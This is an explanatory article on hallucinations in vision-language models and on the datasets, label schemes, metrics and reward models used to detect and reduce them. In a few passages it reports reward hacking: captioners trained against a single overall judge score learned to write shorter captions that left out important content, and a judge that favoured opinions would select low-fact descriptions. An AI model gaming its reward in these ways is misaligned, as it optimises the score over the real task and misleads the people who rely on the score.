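# Training data and reward models for detecting hallucinations in vision-language outputs

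## Hallucinations in vision-language outputs and the models that judge them

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about images. The replies are fluent but sometimes contain hallucinations, which are statements that the image contradicts or does not support. For example, if an image shows three apples on a table and the model writes "There are five apples and a banana", then "five" and "a banana" are hallucinations, and the rest of the sentence is correct.

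Checking answers by hand is slow, so researchers train other models to do it. A judge is any model that assesses another model's output against the image. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, collected 9,000 unedited answers from six small models, averaging about ten words per answer. They found at least one hallucinated word in 56% of the answers about ordinary images and 58% of those about AI-generated images. One of the five question sets, HaloQuest, was designed to provoke hallucinations, so these figures probably overstate the error rate in everyday use.

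### From pixels to words

Most current vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a small connector network converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. In *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) describe a Zyphra model with this design and name Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Molmo among the others that use it.

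*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the image and token sizes for *Gemma 3*, an open model from Google. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks that grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. A token is the unit that a language model processes, which in text is a word or a piece of one. Each visual token represents a region of 56 by 56 pixels, so a small object in the background may be covered by only one or two tokens.

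From there on the model is a text predictor. Write v for the visual tokens, x for the tokens of the question and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer. The model assigns the answer the probability

P(y₁, …, yₙ | v, x) = P(y₁ | v, x) × P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | v, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The model generates text by working through this product from left to right. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that at each step the model picks or samples one token from its distribution over possible next tokens, appends it to the text and repeats. The image serves only as a condition on each next token, alongside the question and the text so far, and no step compares the finished sentence with the image.

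### Why the text drifts from the image

The preceding words also shape the next one, and they can outweigh the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, showed this by comparing captioning systems with two simpler models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the previous words alone. For one photograph, a captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model's first guess for the last word was "fork". Across the captioning systems, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text-only model's predictions.

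The problem persisted after those earlier captioners, in models that use a large language model to write the text. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested four models of that year on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Depending on the model, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent objects in the collection. The models were also more likely to hallucinate objects that often appear with something in the image, such as things usually found with a dining table when the image showed one.

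*FADE* (2026) looks for the cause of hallucinations inside the network. It measures attention layers, which gather information from other tokens, including the visual ones, separately from feed-forward layers, which process each token by itself. The attention layers pushed the output towards the right answer in both correct and hallucinated samples. The middle feed-forward layers pushed towards it in correct samples (+8.4 on the paper's scale) but away from it in hallucinated ones (−3.5). The average for hallucinated samples covers only ten of them, so it is better evidence that the two kinds of layer can conflict than of how often they do.

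Errors can come from misperceiving the image as well as from word habits. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) follows an earlier benchmark in separating "language hallucination", where expectations from text override correct visual evidence, from "visual illusion", where the model misperceives the image. "A banana" could easily come from the many texts that list fruits together, and "five" could come from a failure to tell overlapping apples apart, but a reader cannot tell from the answer alone which kind of error occurred.

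Longer answers are more likely to contain hallucinations. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) measured how strongly each token depended on the image and found that the average for the model LLaVA fell from 0.39 in the first half of a caption to 0.07 in the second. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that the model runs out of things it has recognised while the text still calls for more, and fills the gap with plausible objects. On this account, length itself is not the cause. Hallucinations appeared earlier in the answer when they cropped images to about a third of their area and, in a separate test, when they put two sentences of description into the prompt and requested further details. These experiments used models from 2023, and the effect may be smaller in current ones.

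### What counts as a hallucination

The definition above covers two kinds of hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a contradicted object intrinsic and an unverifiable one extrinsic. "Five apples" is contradicted because the image shows three. "The apples come from a local orchard" may be true, but it is unverifiable because nothing in the image indicates where they came from.

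Datasets disagree about whether a claim is a hallucination if the image neither supports nor contradicts it. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), Mickus, Savelli and colleagues told annotators to mark factual claims that the image cannot verify. The test set of *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training caption writers, counts a claim as hallucinated only if the image contradicts it. The two also treat hedged wording differently. Mickus and colleagues left phrases such as "it looks like" unmarked because they consider expressions of uncertainty desirable, whereas the judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* penalises hedging wherever the image supports a definite claim. Hallucination rates from two datasets can therefore differ even if the models being evaluated behave identically.

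Omission is a separate error from hallucination. "There are some apples" leaves out the number but contains nothing false. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out that confusing the two can reverse a comparison between models. Its example is an existing test in which a judge checks whether a caption mentions a given object. A "no" means the caption left the object out. Wordy models mention more objects, so anyone who read the result as a hallucination score would conclude that they hallucinate less.

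*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the image, from factuality, which is agreement with established knowledge. "These three apples are citrus fruits" can describe the image correctly but is factually wrong, because apples are not citrus fruits. The boundary is not always clear, since under the rule of Mickus and colleagues, a true botanical remark would also count as a hallucination if the image could not confirm it.

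### From object lists to learned judges

Early methods did not use a trained judge. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues proposed in 2018, matches the words of a caption against a list of 80 object types and divides the number of hallucinated objects by the number of objects mentioned. Apples and bananas are both on the list, so the apple answer scores 1/2, but CHAIR misses the wrong count. Li and colleagues found the measure unstable, as rewording the instruction raised the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object from 32.7% to 62.7%. Their alternative, POPE (2023), asks the model yes/no questions such as "Is there a banana in the image?", half of them about objects that are absent. The answers are easy to score, but POPE does not check the model's own descriptions. These can also include counts, colours, positions and words read off signs, which no fixed list of objects covers,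 so checking them requires a model that can process the text and the image together.

### What a judge returns

A verdict can be coarse or fine. The numbers in this table are invented to show the forms.

| Form of verdict | Verdict on "There are five apples and a banana" |
|---|---|
| One score for the answer | 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| One label per sentence | Inaccurate |
| A probability of error per word | five 0.95, apples 0.10, a 0.80, banana 0.97, the others near 0 |
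| A written critique | "The image shows three apples, not five, and no banana." |

A judge can be a reward model, a detector, or both. A reward model returns a number used to choose between outputs or to train a model. A detector marks where in the text the hallucination is, and each continuous stretch it marks is called a span.

Coarse verdicts are easy to use but lose information. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) trained judges on sentence labels and counted a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was, so "There are three apples and a banana" would get the same label as the original answer, although it contains one error instead of two. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that required finer judgments, with entrants giving a probability for every character.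 The target for each character was the share of annotators who marked it, so if two out of three marked the "a" before "banana", its target was 0.67.

Critiques can also be structured. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* compares two captions of the same image, lists their differences and checks each one against the image. For each difference, it records an error type, a reason and, optionally, a severity for either caption. For the apple answer, one entry would cover the number of apples and another the banana, and a program could add up the two errors or weight them differently.

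### Scoring a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its marks with reference marks. Three of the seven words in the apple answer are false: "five", "a" and "banana". Suppose a detector marks only "five apples".

Precision is the share of words marked by the detector that are false, here one of two. Recall is the share of false words that the detector marked, here one of three. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the number of words that are both marked and false by the number that are marked, false, or both. Here only "five" is both marked and false, out of four words in total, so the IoU is 1/4.

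| Unit | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.40 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Characters, with spaces inside spans | 4/11 = 0.36 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0.35 | 4/19 = 0.21 |

The same marks score lower when counted by character, mostly because "apples" is longer than "five". On a single answer, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so IoU is never higher than F1, and IoU scores from one benchmark are not directly comparable with F1 scores from another.

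Current judges are far from perfect on either measure. The best systems in the competition that Vázquez and colleagues describe averaged an IoU of 0.51 across four languages. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the image, the question and the answer with its words numbered, and asked for the numbers of the hallucinated words. Its F1 averaged 70.5% on answers from five models and was 65.8% on answers from a sixth. GPT-6.1-sol had also helped to produce the reference labels, which might have inflated its score. But Gemini-3.8-Flash, which did not help with the labelling, averaged 69.4% on the same five, so the advantage is probably small. Simple signals do much worse. The generating model's own uncertainty about each token gave an F1 of about 25%.

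A useless judge can also get a respectable F1. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA their yes/no questions, with absent objects chosen at random, it answered "yes" 95% of the time. Its recall was 99.8% and its precision 52.3%, for an F1 of 68.7%, compared with 66.7% for a program that always answers "yes".

### What judges are for

The simplest use of a judge is to estimate how often a model hallucinates, by averaging the judge's verdicts over many answers. The same judge can also compare several models. If the judge systematically misses counting errors, a model that often miscounts will look better than it is.

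A second use is best-of-n filtering, which samples n answers to the same question, scores each with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that this leaves the underlying model unchanged, so every question requires generating n answers instead of one. Filtering helps only if at least one of the n answers is good and the reward model can pick it out. Gunjal and colleagues used it with n = 64 to cut the hallucination rate of InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, by 55%.

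Judges can also supply the signal for training the model that writes the answers, which is then called the policy. The training data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same image and question, with one labelled as better.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, commonly with the Bradley-Terry loss. This loss models the probability of a choice as a function of the difference between the two answers' rewards. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximize the reward of the answers it samples, minus a penalty for moving too far from the initial model.

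Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or new samples during training. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, relative to the starting model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly.

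Either method can use a judge model's verdicts instead of people's. The policy then learns whatever raises the score, including behavior nobody intended. *ClaimDiff-RL* trained a captioning model with a judge that gave each caption a single overall score from 0 to 10. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more of what mattered in the image. Rewards based on separately checked claims kept the captions longer and let the developers choose how to balance false claims against missing ones. The same Gemini model served as training judge and evaluator, which makes the error counts somewhat less reliable, but the drop in caption length can be measured without a judge.

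## Which kinds of error the training examples must cover

Judges learn from answers in which people or other models have marked the errors. If every marked error is an invented object, the judge has no examples of wrong counts or misread signs to learn from. The builders of the training data therefore need a list of error types, rules for doubtful cases and enough examples of each type. They also need to include correct answers, so that the judge learns when to mark nothing.

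### Three label schemes

An early scheme divides hallucinations into object errors, which name something that is not in the image; attribute errors, which give something the wrong property; and relation errors, which misstate how things are arranged. Misread text has no obvious place in this scheme.

Mickus and colleagues use five classes of error in SHEEP, the dataset behind the SHROOM-Visions competition. Invention covers anything absent from the image. Mischaracterization covers things that are present but that the answer describes wrongly, including their position. Misread text and miscounting each have their own class, and "other" covers the rest.

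MHALO, a 2025 benchmark for detectors, divides errors into six perception types and six reasoning types. The perception types are errors that a reader can find by looking at the image: wrong objects, misread text, and the wrong number, colour, shape or position of a single thing. The reasoning types are wrong comparisons of quantity, wrong spatial relations between things, faulty logic, faulty calculation, wrong outside knowledge, and misunderstanding the question. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adopted these twelve types to train two judges.

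Suppose an image shows three red apples on a table, next to a price tag that reads "£2 each". The comparison table shows how seven false sentences about this image are classified under each set of definitions.

| False sentence | Object, attribute, relation | SHEEP | MHALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a banana beside the apples." | Object | Invention | Object |
| "There are three pears." | Object | Mischaracterization | Object |
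| "The apples are green." | Attribute | Mischaracterization | Colour |
| "There are five apples." | Attribute | Miscounting | Number |
| "The apples are under the table." | Relation | Mischaracterization | Spatial relation |
| "The tag reads £3 each." | No clear class | Misread text | Misread text |
| "At £2 each, three apples cost £8." | No clear class | Other | Calculation |

Class counts from different datasets are hard to compare because the datasets can classify the same error differently. If an output names the wrong fruit, MHALO labels this an object error, while SHEEP labels it a mischaracterization because the image does contain a fruit. SHEEP also has rules for errors that could fit more than one class. A number misread from a sign is misread text rather than miscounting, and a quotation from a sign that does not exist is an invention.

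Finer classes carry more information, but annotators agree on them less. On the SHEEP answers that a model had preselected, the average overlap between two annotators' spans was 0.42, and it fell to 0.31 when the classes also had to match. In an example from Vázquez and colleagues, an answer claims that the writing on a banner includes "mathematical symbols such as a fraction". Two annotators labelled the claim "other", while a third marked parts of it as misread text. Jin and colleagues asked three people to check the labels on 100 answers, and any two of them agreed 66% to 76% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about the type of error rather than whether the words were false.

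It is unclear whether type labels make a judge better at finding errors. When Jin and colleagues stopped rewarding their 8-billion-parameter judge for naming the right error type, its average detection F1 on MHALO fell from 64.0 to 61.3. Most of the drop came from geometry problems, where F1 fell from 74.7 to 65.2. On one set of image descriptions, F1 rose slightly, from 47.2 to 48.5. For ordinary photographs, the labels may be more useful for checking that the training data cover every kind of error than for improving detection.

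### Borderline cases

Annotators need rules for deciding which statements are errors, because a list of error classes does not determine this. A judge will learn whichever rules the annotators follow.

Hedged statements are difficult to label. SHEEP annotators leave the hedge unmarked but still check the claim behind it, so in "There might be a banana" they would mark "banana" if nothing in the image supports it. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses a five-point severity scale. A tentative claim that something absent is present scores 3, the lowest score that counts as a hallucination. A confident false claim scores 4, and a fabrication with several invented details scores 5. Such a scale distinguishes cautious mistakes from confident ones, which a yes/no label cannot do.

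Interpretive sentences are harder to label because the same sentence can be a fair inference from one image and a guess from another. Under the SHEEP rules, "The man is a teacher" is a hallucination unless the image makes it clear, for instance by showing him in front of a class. "He looks sad because he lost his job" is acceptable if the image shows a termination notice and a box of office belongings. Gunjal and colleagues instead gave interpretive sentences a separate label, "Analysis". Pure opinions such as "The apples look delicious" cannot be checked against the image, so a labeling scheme needs either a separate label for them or an instruction to skip them.

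Similar reasoning applies to claims that the image cannot verify. SHEEP annotators mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as an error when the beach could be anywhere in the tropics, but they accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Both claims rely on outside knowledge, so the test is whether the image provides evidence for a claim.

In a false-premise question, the error is in the question itself. *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about the colour of a flag on top of a building that has no flag. The correct answer rejects the premise. If a model just answers "Red", the false claim that a flag exists appears only in the question, and a detector can mark only "Red".

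In longer answers, it is less clear where an error begins and ends. One SHEEP question asks what the black sheep is doing, and the answer describes it grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators marked "black sheep" as an invention, but one marked the entire answer, another marked two long stretches, and the third marked four shorter ones. Annotators could be told to mark everything asserted about an absent object as false, or only the first mention. Without such a rule, the judge learns a mixture of both.

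### Scarce classes and how to collect more of them

Models make some errors far more often than others. In the English training data for SHROOM-Visions, 44.1% of the labelled spans are mischaracterizations and 40.4% are inventions, as Athar, Ahsan and Jung report in *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions* (2026). Misread text, miscounting and "other" make up the remaining 15.5%. The imbalance is greater in HalluScope, which has twelve types. Wrong objects account for 25.5% of its 141,156 training spans, and misunderstood questions for 0.34%. Its test set has only seven misunderstood-question spans, so finding one more or one fewer changes recall for that type by 14 percentage points.

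A judge can score fairly well by always naming the most common class. In *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions*, Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko (2026) measured how well their detector's error probabilities matched the annotators' marks, with credit only where the class was also right. Giving every span the most frequent class scored 0.248, averaged over four languages, while a trained classifier scored 0.336. An average over all spans can therefore hide failure on rare classes, so Jin and colleagues also report an average that weights every type equally. Their larger judge scored 59.6 on the pooled spans and 51.7 on the equally weighted average.

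Mickus and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance with class-aware sampling, which uses predicted error classes to choose which answers to annotate. They first had Gemma 3 assign one of the SHEEP classes, or "no hallucination", to every model answer collected. They kept every answer with a predicted text or counting error, then sampled from the others to balance invention and mischaracterization as far as possible.

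The method depends on the model that selects the answers, and Gemma 3 was not very reliable. On randomly sampled answers, its label matched at least one annotator's only 46% to 57% of the time, depending on which model had written the answer. Many of the answers it flagged had no errors, which used up annotators' time. It also missed many errors that annotators found in the random sample, and selecting answers this way makes the kinds of error it misses less likely to enter the training set. The class frequencies in that set also no longer match those in the answers models give in use.

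The rare classes stayed rare even though about half of the English training answers (1,881 of 3,799) came from this selection. The 15.5% therefore already includes the selection's effect.

Another option is to repeat the scarce examples during training, which gives a class more weight but adds no images or wordings. Synthetic errors add variety for kinds of error that models seldom make. SmurfCat, a team in the competition, combined the two methods, but the overview does not report the effect of each separately. Jin and colleagues found that their base model answered most text-reading questions correctly, so they had another model insert errors into correct answers. These altered answers make up 87.2% of their training examples in that category.

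Scarce training data is only one reason a class can be difficult. Inventions are far more common than misread text in the training data, yet the competition's systems averaged an F1 of only 0.11 on inventions in the English test set, compared with 0.21 on misread text. This may be partly because an invented event can extend over several clauses, while a misread word has clear boundaries. The test set also includes answers written by people who aimed for an even spread of the four main classes.

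### Questions and images that provoke errors

Rare errors occur more often when the questions prompt them. HaloQuest contains 7,748 questions of three kinds, and the examples below come from the dataset.

| Kind of question | Number | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 3,002 | "Are the man's earring made out of gold or silver?" | He wears no earrings. |
| Visually challenging | 3,156 | "What is the last letter on the sign on the building?" | D |
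| Insufficient context | 1,590 | "What is the name of this city?" | The image does not show it. |

Wang and colleagues combined photographs with AI-generated pictures and kept those that were unusual but still comprehensible. For each image, crowdworkers wrote one question about a visual element that nobody could answer from the image, and another about a subtle detail with a clear, objective answer. More questions were generated with language models from a long, error-prone caption. The pipeline split the caption into short statements, people marked each one true or false, and a model then turned it into a question.

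As a final filter, existing models attempted the HaloQuest questions, and reviewers discarded or rewrote those that seemed too easy. Every open model that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024 scored below 36%. The filter helps HaloQuest elicit many errors, but it also ties the questions to the weaknesses of models from that period, so a current model may fail on different questions.

VISaGE (2025) provokes errors through its images. It pairs photographs of atypical objects, such as a three-legged cat or a boat that serves as an ambulance, with questions about their unusual properties. A model that relies on common word patterns is likely to answer that the cat has four legs. This error is useful for training because the answer would be right for almost any other cat.

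Mickus and colleagues used both sources for SHEEP, keeping only real photographs. As a result, 74.7% of the English training answers contain at least one marked span. Athar and colleagues included this base rate in the prompt for their largest judge, but noted that it could lead the judge to flag an answer because errors were common rather than because the image contradicted it. The judge flagged 83.3% of the English test answers, close to the 84.5% in which annotators had marked at least one span. The prompt did not inflate the overall rate on this test, but it would probably cause many false alarms on everyday answers, where errors are less common.

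### Correct examples

Clean answers teach a judge to leave correct text alone. Some training methods provide little of this. Jin and colleagues turned correct answers into training examples by inserting errors, and part of the reward for their judge is

exp(−(n − m)² / m)

where n is the number of spans that the judge marks and m is the number of true error spans. If an answer has two errors and the judge marks three spans, this factor is exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. For a clean answer, m is zero and the formula has no value. Training on clean answers would therefore need a separate rule, for example a reward of 1 for marking nothing and 0 otherwise.

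Detectors can also be too cautious about marking errors. Only 15.5% of the English test answers in SHROOM-Visions had no marked error, but the competing systems left 31.8% of answers unmarked on average. In Chinese, the figures were 25.5% and 46.0%.

The choice of correct examples matters as well as their number. If the training data contain only ordinary true statements and strange false ones, a judge can learn to flag whatever sounds unlikely. The data should therefore include surprising but true statements, such as "The cat has three legs," which is true of the cat in VISaGE. They should also include correct rejections of a false premise, such as "There is no flag on top of the building." A judge that has learned to flag the names of absent objects would wrongly flag this sentence.

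A near-miss is a correct sentence that differs from a false one by a word or two. For an image of three apples, "There are three apples" is true and "There are five apples" is false. Adding the same two sentences with an image of five apples reverses the labels. Each sentence is then true once and false once, so the wording alone does not predict the label.

### What a judge scores for flagging nothing

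A useless judge can look good because most words in a typical answer are correct. The table compares three judges on a hypothetical 1,000 words, 80 of which (8%) are false.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 92% | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds 60 false words and wrongly flags 80 others | 90% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Flags everything | 8% | 0.08 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

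The judge that flags nothing has the highest accuracy, although it finds no errors. F1 and IoU show this failure here because the table pools all the words. SHROOM-Visions instead computes IoU for each answer and averages the results, and a judge gets a score of 1 for flagging nothing in a clean answer. On the English test set, a judge that never flags anything therefore scores 0.155, the share of clean answers. It scores 0.296 on the randomly sampled answers and 0.013 on the human-written ones, almost all of which contain an error. An IoU of 0.30 would therefore barely beat this baseline on the random answers but would be well above it on the human-written ones.

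The same imbalance affects training, since a judge can reduce its average error per word by giving every word a low probability of being false. Kulakov and colleagues counter this with an additional objective, the Tversky loss, which rewards a high value of

TP / (TP + 0.7 × FN + 0.3 × FP)

where TP is the number of false characters the detector finds, FN the number it misses and FP the number it flags wrongly. A miss therefore costs more than twice as much as a false alarm. Applied to words, the middle judge in the table gets 60 / (60 + 14 + 24), or 0.61. With 80 misses and 20 false alarms instead, it would get 0.49. Their detector also estimates whether the answer contains any error at all, and marks nothing if that estimate is too low.

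## Labels from people: marking and correcting false passages

A person who finds an error in an answer can mark the false words or correct them. People can also pick the better of two answers without saying where the errors are. The format determines how much work each label takes and how much a judge or a policy can learn from it.

### M-HalDetect: 16,000 marked descriptions

In 2023 Gunjal and colleagues built M-HalDetect, the dataset behind the sentence-level judges described earlier. They took 4,000 photographs from MSCOCO's validation set, because a model might repeat text it had seen with the training photographs. InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions of each photograph, 16,000 in all. The descriptions of 800 photographs served as the test set. Some prompts asked for the "overall mood or atmosphere", which invited opinions as well as facts.

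Ten annotators marked the descriptions after passing a training course with at least 85% accuracy on example tasks. They could split a sentence into segments and give each segment its own label.

| Label | When annotators used it |
|---|---|
| Accurate | The objects exist, and their descriptions and relationships match the image |
| Inaccurate | An object is absent, a description is wrong, or an interpretation is implausible |
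| Analysis | The segment is a subjective interpretation that the image does not directly show |
| Unsure | The annotator could not decide (a last resort) |

Unmarked words counted as Accurate. This let annotators skip phrases such as "The image features", but any error they overlooked was also labeled Accurate.

### How the classifier works

Gunjal and colleagues turned InstructBLIP itself into a judge in four steps.

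1. They kept the weights that InstructBLIP had learned for writing text, since these already relate words to image content.
2. They replaced its final layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with a classification head. This is a small layer that gives one probability per label.
3. They ran the image, the prompt and the whole description through the model once. At the last token of each segment, they compared the head's output with the annotator's label, and they ignored the output at all other tokens. The last token is the earliest point at which the model has processed the whole segment.
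4. They trained the language model and the head with the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability given to the correct label. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The parts that process the image stayed fixed.

Training only the new head lowered accuracy by around 20%, so the language model's existing features were not enough by themselves.

One version of the judge classified the annotators' segments and another classified whole sentences. For the sentence labels, Unsure segments counted as Inaccurate. With two classes, the segment version was right 84% of the time and the sentence version 79%. The segment version required the segment boundaries, which aren't marked in a new answer, so only the sentence version could score new text.

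To score a whole description, the judge averages over its S sentences:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_S) / S

where p is the probability that a sentence contains no hallucination. A perfect score is 0. Suppose one description has sentence probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another has 0.7 three times. Both average 0.7, but the first scores −0.47 and the second −0.36, because the logarithm penalises a single sentence that is probably false. Dividing by S stops long descriptions from losing points just for having more sentences. It also means that a description can dilute a false sentence by adding safe ones.

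More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped much. In one test, F1 was 71.4% with a quarter of the training data, 73.9% with half and 74.1% with all of it.

### Why the judge overrated opinions

The two-class judge treated Analysis as Accurate. In early experiments it detected hallucinations but gave very high scores to opinionated text, which Gunjal and colleagues suggest is because opinions are easier to classify. "The scene feels lively" is almost never labelled false, whatever the image shows, so the judge can score it higher than a correct description such as "Three people are crossing the street", which has to be checked against the image. Best-of-n filtering with such a judge would favour descriptions that state fewer facts.

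Giving Analysis its own class meant that a high probability of Analysis no longer had to count as a high probability of accuracy. The three-class judge found errors about as well as the two-class judge when the researchers merged its Accurate and Analysis verdicts afterwards. They used only the three-class judge for filtering, so the size of the extra class's benefit is unknown.

### Results of filtering

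People then marked descriptions of 50 other photographs. The table gives the share of words that were false, leaving out Analysis.

| Model | Candidates per image | Before filtering | After filtering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 29% | 13% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 16 | 29% | 18% | 38% |
| LLaVA | 16 | 19.5% | 16.6% | 15% |
| mPLUG-OWL | 16 | 52.4% | 29.3% | 44% |

The paper's abstract gives the reduction for mPLUG-OWL as 57%, but the ratings work out to 44%. Either way, a judge trained only on InstructBLIP's errors also helped two other models. When the researchers kept the lowest-scoring of 64 InstructBLIP descriptions, 47% of the words were false, so the scores did separate good descriptions from bad ones. All three models date from 2023. Current models make different errors, so the sizes of these reductions are a poor guide to what to expect from them.

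### Training directly on marked segments

M-HalDetect has no preference pairs for ordinary DPO, so Gunjal and colleagues devised fine-grained DPO (FDPO), which treats each marked segment as a training example. Let x be the image, the prompt and the text before the segment, and let y be the segment. FDPO computes

r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the policy and π_ref is the model before training. The loss is −log σ(βr) for an Accurate segment and −log σ(−βr) for an Inaccurate one, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β is 0.5. Training therefore makes accurate segments more probable and inaccurate ones less probable.

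Suppose the original model writes the false segment "and a banana" with probability 0.2. At the start of training, r is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.53 if training lowers the probability to 0.1, and rises to 0.88 if training raises it to 0.4.

FDPO does not compare pairs of answers, so the proof that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF does not apply to it. In DPO, the reward of an answer is β times the log ratio plus a term that depends only on the question, and this term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. FDPO has no second answer to cancel the term, so it leaves the term out.

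FDPO nevertheless lowered InstructBLIP's share of false words from 29% to 17% without generating many candidates for each image. That training ignored the Analysis segments. When the researchers treated Analysis as undesirable too, the share was 30%, slightly worse than without training. They suspect that InstructBLIP often ended a description with an opinion, and that making this ending less likely led the model to continue after it had run out of accurate things to describe. They also noticed that FDPO made descriptions slightly more generic, which a count of false words does not measure.

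### RLHF-V: corrected answers

Marking false passages shows a policy what to avoid but not what to write instead. Yu, Yao and colleagues, in *RLHF-V* (2024), raised this objection to M-HalDetect and had annotators rewrite the false segments. In their example, one answer gives the time on a tower clock as 11:50 and another gives it as 11:20. Ranking the two answers would not reveal the right time, 15:26, but a correction supplies it.

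The annotators corrected about 1,400 answers from Muffin, an open model. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or about 3,700 corrected segments in total. Of these, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Each original and its correction form a preference pair in which most of the words are identical. Yu and colleagues argue that this removes two distractions in ordinary pairs: random differences in wording, and superficial patterns that happen to accompany the preferred answer. Corrections may still share such patterns, for example if annotators usually replace a detailed claim with a shorter one.

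Since only a few words differ, the researchers gave those words more weight. Their variant, dense DPO, computes the log probability of an answer as

[sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens] / (number unchanged + γ × number corrected)

with γ set to 5. If 6 of an answer's 60 tokens are corrections, they make up 10% of the tokens but 30/84, or 36%, of the weight.

Yu and colleagues had people check the trained model's answers to 146 prompts. The share of answers with a false object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, the 34.8% reduction given in the paper's abstract. The share with an error of any kind fell by 26%, from 74.7% to 55.5%.

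The corrections account for only part of the improvement, because the researchers also trained the model on VQAv2, a collection of human-written answers to questions about images. That training alone lowered the share of answers with any error to 65.1%, half of the total drop. It did not reduce object errors, so the improvement in those probably comes from the corrections. Giving corrected words extra weight had little measurable effect. With ordinary DPO, which lacks this weighting, 57.5% of the answers had an error, a difference of about three answers out of 146.

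### Corrections against ranked pairs

RLHF-V also did better than LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained with 10,000 ranked pairs and made errors in 72.6% of its answers. The two models differ in their language models and training methods as well as their labels, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the label format.

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced their corrections with 2,200 of the ranked pairs, chosen because they concerned hallucination. Training on 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate to training on the 2,200 pairs. But the annotators had corrected answers from the model being trained, Muffin, while the ranked pairs came from a project with a different model. Corrections may have been more efficient partly because they addressed Muffin's own mistakes. When the researchers trained LLaVA on the same corrections with the same method, its hallucination rate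 fell by only 5.9%.

The apple answer, an example from Kulakov and colleagues, shows what each format records. Suppose a second answer says only "There are five apples".

| Format | Label | Work for the annotator | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The second answer is better | Compare two answers and make one choice | Which answer is better, but not why |
| Marking | "five" and "a banana" are false | Check every claim and select the false words | Where the errors are |
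| Correcting | "There are three apples" | Check every claim and find out what is true | Where the errors are and what should replace them |

A ranking between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and this one does not show that "five" is wrong in both. A correction carries the most information. A program can compare it with the original to find the changed words, and the two texts together form a preference pair. A program can also rank answers by counting the marked errors in each, although a simple count treats a wrong colour and an invented person as equally serious.

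Corrections probably take the most time per answer. An annotator may see at once that "five" is wrong for a crowd of people but need much longer to count the crowd. Some errors can't be corrected, such as a misquote of a sign that is too blurred to read, and the annotator can then only delete the claim. Marks are usually enough to train a detector, because it only has to find errors. Corrections are more useful for training a policy. Ranking remains useful for qualities that can't be tied to a specific passage, such as whether an answer leaves out something important.

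### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

Two annotators can agree often just because one label is very common. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the share of paired judgments that differ. D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives about 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value.

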